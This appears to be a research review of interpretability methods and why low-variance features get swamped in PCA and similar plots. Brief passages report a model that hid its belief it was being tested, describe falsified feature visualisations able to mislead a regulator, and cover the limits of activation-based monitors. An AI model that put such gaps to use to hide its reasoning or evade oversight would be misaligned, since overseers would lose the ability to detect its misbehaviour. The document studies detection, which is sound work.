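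The direction also affects the models' output. Marks and Tegmark subtracted the average activity for false statements about cities from the average for true ones, using statements with and without "not". They then added the resulting vector to the activity for false statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 1 means that the model labels these false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the effect was 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the largest. Subtracting the vector from the activity for true statements had effects of 0.97 and 0.95.

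Later studies have narrowed down what such a direction represents. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. The probes transferred well from one kind to another but nearly failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Their AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one) was about 0.55 on these lies, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them. But shifting the model's activity along a direction shared by all the kinds slightly worsened its answers, so a probe can easily read a direction that the model makes little use of.

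What a model represents as true can also change with the conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed a dialogue about machine consciousness to Google's Gemma 3 27B. For questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", the answers that had been on the "factual" side of the direction moved to the other side, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. The representation of truth in these models is therefore less fixed than the first plots suggested, but a simple plot can still show this abstract property.

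### What matching the inputs does

The plots are so clear partly because Marks and Tegmark built the datasets to vary as little as possible in anything but truth. The number comparisons use only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, because when the range went down to one, the size of the numbers dominated the top components. The researchers read the activity at the full stop. When they read it at the last word instead, the plots sometimes grouped statements by that word, with every sentence about China together whether true or false. Reading every statement at the same kind of token probably also reduces the effect of the nearly constant signals that dominate unselected text, since a signal that is the same in every statement adds no variance.

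A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model's activity varies along three perpendicular directions, with a variance of 16 for the topic, 4 for the form of the sentence and 1 for truth. True statements sit at +1 on the truth direction and false ones at −1. There are three ways to make truth more prominent without changing the model:

| What goes into the PCA | Topic | Form | Truth | Share held by truth |
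|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed statements | 16 | 4 | 1 | 5% |
| Statements with one form and nearly the same topic | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Averages of 25 random statements with the same truth value | 0.64 | 0.16 | 1 | 56% |
| Differences between two statements that match except in truth | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

Among mixed statements, truth is the third component, and a two-dimensional plot leaves it out. In every other row it is the first. Averaging works because unrelated variation partly cancels. If truth has variance $v$ and everything else has variance $V$, averaging $n$ independent statements raises truth's share to

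$$\frac{v}{v + V/n}.$$

In the last row, topic and form cancel exactly. Each difference is +2 or −2 along the truth direction, depending on which statement comes first, so the variance is 4.

A property can be made less prominent just as easily. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, two versions of each film review, one labelled positive and one negative. They then applied PCA to the differences in activity between the two versions. The first component predicted the review's real sentiment well. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each pair, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and the first component predicted the added word instead.

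A plot of the first three components still showed sentiment, though less prominently, so the model had not lost the feature. A more realistic distraction, a sentence giving a character's opinion of the film, had the same effect.

The result also shows a limit of subtraction. Both versions of a review ended in the same word, so subtraction should have cancelled any effect the word had equally on both. Presumably the word also changed how the label affected the activity, and subtraction does not remove that change.

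These are cases of swamping in large models, and the swamping feature is about as simple as a feature can be. But adding a single word was enough to cause the swamping. Depending on the inputs, sentiment in the same model can be the most visible feature in a plot or nearly invisible.

### Subtracting one model's activity from another's

Researchers often use subtraction to find directions for character traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes how this works for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. Another language model rates how altruistic each response is, and these ratings give pairs of one altruistic and one non-altruistic response. The altruism vector is the average difference in activity within these pairs, the same kind of difference vector that flipped the toy network's answers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that language models' default helpful persona is also linked to a single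 direction, and that a model can drift along it during some kinds of conversation.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, took differences between whole models instead of between responses. They studied 33 models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further to change them in one narrow way. Twenty had learned a set of false facts, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game about a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The original models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

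The researchers ran each altered model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activity at each of the first five tokens. They translated this average difference into related words, which for the cat-loving model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added it to the altered model's activity while the model wrote.

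To measure how informative the differences were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which did not know what the fine-tuning was for:

| What the agent had | Models whose broad purpose it identified | Models it described in detail |
|---|---|---|
| The differences and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No differences and 50 test prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent still identified 82% of the purposes when it had the differences but could not send any prompts.

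Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be unrealistic. Ordinary training to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent could reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. They think the traces come from overfitting. The examples in a narrow dataset share a theme, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time, even when the text is about something else.

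This makes the result weaker evidence about complex features than it appears from the numbers. A love of cats is a property of the model, not of the web text it is processing. The averaged trace is a constant shift, so it explains none of the variance across inputs, however large it is. PCA subtracts the mean first, so the trace would not appear in a plot of the altered model alone. It is visible only by comparison with a second model.

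### Averaging before PCA

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used averaging to follow a decision as it developed. In their game, a player can press four buttons that each show red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After up to 15 rounds, the player must name the biased button.

They recorded the activity of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, as it played 50 games at a low reasoning level and 50 at a high one. They explain that a PCA on the individual games would have mixed in variance from differences between games and hidden how the activity changed from round to round, so they averaged the activity over all games in which the model made the same choice in the same round. With 16 rounds, including the final answer, and four buttons, this gave 64 averages for each reasoning level.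 If the model chose the buttons about equally often, each average combined about a dozen games, which would cut the variance from unrelated differences between games to roughly a twelfth.

The top four components accounted for about 64% of the variance at low reasoning and 61% at high reasoning. These are shares of the variance among the averages, so they aren't comparable to shares measured on individual inputs.

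The researchers then placed a single game in this space. The evidence began to favour button A over button C around round 11. At high reasoning, the model's activity left C's region in round 12, passed briefly through B's and stayed in A's from round 14. At low reasoning, it stayed near C throughout. So a quantity that depends on the game's whole history was visible as a path between four points.

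The plot shows only one game, and Guiomar and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. It is also unclear how complex the plotted feature is. The feature is the model's choice of button, measured in one of the earliest layers near the end of the written reasoning, when the text may already name the button. Probes trained at one reasoning level failed at the other, which is evidence against the probes only detecting the button's letter in the text, since a letter should look much the same at both levels. But the model may still have weighed the evidence mostly in its written reasoning, with the early layer only representing the result.

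### Hard to compute, easy to read

The same reasoning leads to a more general reply, that truth was never hard to show in a plot. A feature may take a lot of computation to work out from the input, but once the early layers have computed it, later layers can represent it as simply as a bit copied from the input.

There is good evidence that a complex property can come to stand out more than one of the simpler properties needed to compute it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared two directions in Llama-3.1-8B, using statements about which country a city is in, with and without "not". One direction tracks whether the city is really in the named country, so it gives the wrong answer whenever the statement contains "not". The other tracks whether the statement is true, which is an XOR-like combination of the first property and the presence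 of "not". In layer 7, the simpler direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the truth direction about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers the truth direction explained more while the simpler one faded.

However, a feature can be easy to read and still explain little variance, as the hard feature did in the toy perceptron. The reply explains why probes for truth work so well, but truth is visible in a plot only if its signal is also strong compared with everything around it.

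A complex feature may be strong because the model uses it often. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified model that makes more confident predictions after a true statement. If large models do something similar, truth would help with far more predictions than, say, the identity of one city. The hard feature in the toy experiments, by contrast, affected exactly one output. A truth direction with a large variance shows that complex features aren't always weak, but is consistent with the finding that they tend to be weaker than simple features with the same role.

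Harder properties were much less visible. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and equations with one to three operations. They plotted the activity in layer 25, using the best direction their probe found as one axis. True and false statements formed separate clusters for single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts. The two groups overlapped almost completely when the statements involved counting over five or six cities. True and false equations separated only when they had a single operation.

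One axis of the plot was the probe's own direction, so other features can't have hidden these properties by taking up the first components. The information was harder to read from a single direction. A probe trained on counting over five cities still scored an AUROC of 0.82, well above chance but far below the nearly perfect scores for single facts. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer these questions, so it may never have computed some of the missing properties. The harder statements were also longer. Even so, the complex properties that stand out in plots seem to be the easier ones.

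### Properties that nobody has chosen

Each of these designs requires researchers to choose a variable in advance. Marks and Tegmark had to choose truth before they could write statements that differed in little else. Computing the altruism vector requires responses already rated for altruism, and Guiomar and colleagues grouped their recordings by the model's choices before looking for structure in them.

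Minder and colleagues come closest to finding something unknown, since their agent was not told what the fine-tuning was for. But the researchers knew that each pair of models differed by one narrow round of training, and they had the original model to subtract. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) requires similarly little prior knowledge. In one of its examples, ordinary PCA was applied to handwritten digits on top of photographs of grass, and the top components showed the grass. The contrastive method takes a second set of pictures, with grass but no digits, and looks for variation that is stronger in the first set. The user needs to know what is uninteresting, but not that there are digits to find.

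But these methods also remove features nobody meant to remove. Suppose the model in the worked example represents a fourth property that no one has thought of, which has a variance of 1 and is independent of the rest. Among mixed statements, this property has the same variance as truth. Averaging 25 statements with the same truth value leaves the variance of truth at 1 but cuts the variance of the unknown property to 0.04. If the two statements in every matched pair have the same value of the unknown property, subtraction removes it completely.

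## What this means for visualising features

The researchers who made the clear plots of truth already knew what they were looking for. Someone exploring an unfamiliar model doesn't have that advantage, and their risk of missing a complex feature depends on the kind of plot they make.

### Component plots and simplified models

A plot of two principal components leaves out all the others. To test whether the others matter, one can delete them from the activations, run the rest of the network on what remains, and check which answers change.

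When Lampinen and colleagues ran this test on a two-feature network, keeping two components preserved the easy answers, but the hard ones stayed at chance until they kept at least four. The test can therefore reveal that a plot is incomplete. About half of the second output's answers would be wrong, which a researcher could notice without knowing that this output depends on whether a sum is odd or even.

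The hard feature separated along the third component in plots of a similar network, but this doesn't show that three components are enough. Two groups can be visibly separate in a plot even when the output layer's fixed cut-off no longer falls between them.

A simplified network can also pass the test on familiar inputs and fail on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. It finds that bracket using attention in the second layer, where each token has a query vector and a key vector, and attends most to tokens whose keys match its query. The researchers reduced the keys and queries to their top few dimensions,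 using a method closely related to PCA.

| Test strings | Original model | Model reduced to four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket patterns from training, with different bracket types | Perfect | Nearly always makes the same prediction |
| New patterns, familiar depth | Almost perfect | Often makes a different prediction |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% correct | Often makes a different prediction |

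Even with eight dimensions, the reduced model did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, which the original model handled well. The reduced vectors seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and to lose finer detail. Whether the depth is odd or even is also easy to compute, while the exact depth requires counting. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so whether it is odd or even depends only on the bracket's position in the string.

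Studying only a simplified model can also lead someone to overestimate the original. When Friedman and colleagues made each token attend only to its best match, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deep nesting.

They found a similar gap in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Models with simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where the model had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier name, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code often indicates which bracket comes next.

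Lampinen and colleagues suggest that their toy results "hint at a possible basis" for these failures. If the harder tests require more complex features, those features may have less variance and so disappear first when only the top components are kept. This suggestion is not fully independent, because Lampinen co-wrote both papers. Friedman and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation. They chose the dimensions using training strings, which were at most ten levels deep, so the choice could not take deeper strings into account.

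Either way, anyone who uses the deletion test to check a plot should include difficult and unfamiliar inputs, because the network may not need the missing feature for familiar ones.

### Plots based on neighbours

t-SNE and UMAP are less prone to crowding than PCA because they don't need a separate axis for each feature. The t-SNE plot of a network with four easy features and one hard one had room for all 32 combinations of values, since a group can go anywhere on the page.

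As the number of features grows, there are eventually too few data points to form a cluster for every combination. Twelve yes-or-no features have 4,096 combinations, as many as there were strings in the toy training set, so each group would contain one point on average. With more features, most groups would be empty, and the remaining clusters would reflect whichever features most influenced distance.

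Swamping therefore still occurs in neighbour plots, but in a different form. A PCA plot can leave out a hard feature's direction entirely, whereas a neighbour plot may still show a faint split inside a larger cluster. In the toy plots, a viewer would need the marker shapes to find most of these splits. Setting UMAP to use fewer neighbours might make them clearer, but it could also show groups that aren't there. A faint split is a reason to test for a feature, but not seeing one is very weak evidence that the feature is absent.

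### Synthesised images

Low variance can't hide a feature in an image synthesised for its unit, but a researcher has to choose which units to visualise and could easily miss that one in a layer with thousands. If the researcher takes directions from PCA or a dictionary, the images will also omit any features those methods missed.

A single synthesised input can also be misleading when a feature is complex, whatever the feature's variance. Suppose a unit is fully active when four bits have an odd sum. Eight of the 16 possible patterns satisfy this, including 1000 and 0111, but a synthesised input would show only one. Someone who saw 1000 might conclude that the unit detects a 1 in the first position, although it responds just as strongly to 0111. A unit that copies one bit doesn't have this problem, because that bit has the same value in every input that activates the unit.

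*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves a much more general version of this point. Suppose someone knows which inputs activate a unit most and least, and the activation for each. If they guess the midpoint of those two activations for every other input, they are never wrong by more than half the range. For an arbitrary neural network, no way of interpreting the two inputs can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, so the two inputs could still be informative about many real units.

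The researchers therefore tested an ordinary image classifier, Inception-V1. They synthesised an image for each class and compared the activity it produced with the activity produced by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means that photographs of cats were about as similar to a synthesised cat as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

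Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a network's owner could falsify the images. They added a small circuit that detects whether an input is a photograph or a synthesised image and switches a unit's behaviour accordingly. Every image for the last layer could then show the wrong class, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical images without changing the network's accuracy. A company could therefore mislead a regulator who relied on such images.

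They recommend using synthesised images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with real examples. This advice is sensible, but real examples can also mislead if they all come from one narrow set.

The choice of network may account for some of the difficulty. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it does.

 

Almost none of the units in Inception-V1's last layer made sense to researchers at first. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design. He reports that people can easily interpret 99–100% of the units in that layer after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data. He calls his essay informal and presents its thesis as a working hypothesis. If he is right, a unit chosen for visualisation is more likely to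 be interpretable. But a unit can be easy to interpret and still carry a second, weaker signal, as units in the toy network did.

### Descriptions in words

A newer alternative is to translate activations into English. Some methods train a language model to answer specific questions about another model's activations, which helps only if somebody asks the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no question. It uses two copies of the model under study:

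1. The verbaliser receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $t$.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector $\mathrm{AR}(t)$.
3. Training rewards both for making the second vector close to the first.

As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) sets out, the loss is the average squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(t)\rVert_2^2.$$

This is the same kind of error that biases dictionary methods towards high-variance features. In the two-unit layer from the start of this report, a description that gives only the easy feature's value removes 9 of the 10 units of squared error, while one that gives only the hard feature's value removes 1. A short description would therefore reduce the error most by mentioning the easy feature first. Crowding is also a problem, because a paragraph has room for a few dozen properties at most.

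Squared error can also give no credit at all for describing a relation. Suppose two units each take the value +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common:

| Content of the description | Activations that fit | Best reconstruction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Unit 1 is positive | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The two units agree | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |

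The second and third descriptions each rule out half the possibilities, but only the second reduces the error. Whether the units agree is the negation of XOR, so here a more complex property does not reduce the error, even though both units vary equally.

Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, proposes Flow-NLA as a remedy for this kind of blindness. It rewards a description for narrowing down the range of activations that fit it, rather than for a single best guess. Chen developed it mainly to reduce invented details and poor writing. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it slowed the growth of both without making the descriptions less useful.

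Invented details are the best-known weakness of the original method. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that false claims about the text a model has read do not become rarer with training, and Chen found that unsupported details increase even as the descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Readers therefore have to worry about invented features as well as missing ones.

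The descriptions have still been useful in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed someone was testing it but did not write this down. They checked such findings with other methods. "Someone is testing me" is a fairly abstract property, so the descriptions can reveal at least some complex features.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or show that the model made something up without saying so. Scores on every test improved early in training, but longer training could lower some of them, possibly because rebuilding the activations more accurately is a different goal from describing what an auditor needs to know. They also reduced false claims and improved the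 scores by letting the method use several layers and positions at once.

The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved in *Circuits Updates* (2026), reads out concepts from a layer using the average effect of small changes in the activations on what the model computes later. This could help with swamping. In the toy network, the hard feature's signal was weak but the output was very sensitive to it, so a measure that includes sensitivity would give it more weight than variance does. The improved version more reliably found the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey present the work as preliminary.

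Anthropic's interpretability team now relies on tools of this general kind. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The work is urgent partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

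### Repairing a plot

Someone who suspects swamping can remove the features they already know about by fitting the regression that measures variance explained, subtracting its predictions from the activations, and running PCA on the remainder. In the two-unit layer, subtracting the easy feature leaves only the hard feature's variance. The same approach worked on the dominant component in language models.

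Removing easy features becomes risky when they are correlated with hard ones. If an easy and a hard feature agree on 90% of inputs, subtracting everything the easy one predicts also removes 64% of the hard one's variance. Removal also becomes laborious when there are hundreds of easy features to find and subtract.

A researcher does not always need to name the features. All the points in one cluster of a t-SNE plot probably share the same easy values, so plotting that cluster alone would make the hard feature more likely to show up. With four easy features and 4,096 strings, each of the 16 clusters would have about 256 points. But twenty easy features would divide the same strings among about a million possible clusters, leaving too few points in each to be useful.

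Rescaling every direction to equal variance seems to solve the problem in one step, but it amplifies noise. Suppose that in the toy network's 64-dimensional layer each feature has one direction to itself:

| Part of the activity | Share before rescaling | Share after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Easy feature | 50% | 1.6% |
| Hard feature | 5% | 1.6% |
| The other 62 directions | 45% | 97% |

The features now have equal variance, but the hard one accounts for a smaller share of the total than before. PCA can no longer rank the directions, because they all have the same variance, and in a t-SNE plot the other 62 directions would largely determine which points are neighbours. One could rescale only the top components and discard the rest, but then the choice of what to keep again depends on variance.

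Changing the measure of distance doesn't help much either. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by the distances between their representations of the same inputs. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. The pattern was similar when the researchers used the angle between representations, which ignores their size.

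Looking past the top components is simpler, and it would have revealed the hard feature in every toy network with up to four easy features. Friedman and colleagues did this when they plotted the first component against the third to show bracket depth. But six components form 15 pairs, 50 form 1,225, and all 768 in GPT-2 form 294,528, which is too many to inspect by eye.

The choice of inputs may matter more than any of these adjustments. Matched inputs can bring out a feature researchers already have in mind, while a wider variety of inputs gives unexpected features a chance to vary. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, neuroscientists long studied the retina with simple bars and grids. They later used more natural images and found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. No analysis of the earlier recordings could have revealed this response, because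 nothing in those experiments moved that way.

### Why interventions leave gaps

Changing the activity along a direction can confirm that the direction matters, but it can't show that researchers have found every important direction. As Lampinen and colleagues pointed out in 2025, researchers usually choose what to change with tools such as PCA, regression or clustering, so their interventions also miss whatever those tools missed.

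A strong intervention can also hide another cause. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the sum of two signals, $x$ and $y$, exceeds 1. On a particular input, $x$ is 0.8 and $y$ is 0.5, so the answer is "yes". Without $y$, it would be "no". A researcher who raises $x$ by 10 gets "yes" whatever $y$ is, and may conclude that $x$ alone controls the answer. Making smaller changes or removing one signal at a time would make this mistake less likely, but the researcher would have to know about $y$ to remove it.

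Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of what the system does. In the toy network, changing the easy feature never affects the second output, so something else must control that output. A researcher who notices this knows to keep looking, even if the plot shows nothing more. The same reasoning is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has a complete list of its behaviours. Researchers can still make progress by testing the model in many different situations and looking for behaviour that the known features don't explain.

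### The streetlight effect

Lampinen and colleagues worry that researchers across a whole field may concentrate on features with strong signals because they can detect them reliably, and neglect weaker ones that also matter. They call this a "streetlight effect", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. The problem would be worse if the strongest signals were also the easiest to interpret, since each success would then make the tools seem more complete than they are.

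The researchers still see some value in analysing representations, because the easy features that stand out in their networks do affect the outputs. A network that computes both an easy feature and a hard one looks similar to a network that computes only the easy one, partly because they share that computation. Strong features also influence what a network learns next, so knowing about them helps predict its later behaviour.

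This defence is convincing for many purposes. A picture that reveals one harmful feature is useful even if it misses many others. The defence is much less convincing when someone wants to show that a model has no harmful features, because a weak feature and an absent one can look the same. The recent change at Anthropic fits the first use, finding harmful features, and so does a similar change at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how the interpretability team there moved from reverse-engineering whole models to more practical problems. A monitor that catches some misbehaviour is worth having, but the model may still be doing something that the monitor can't detect.
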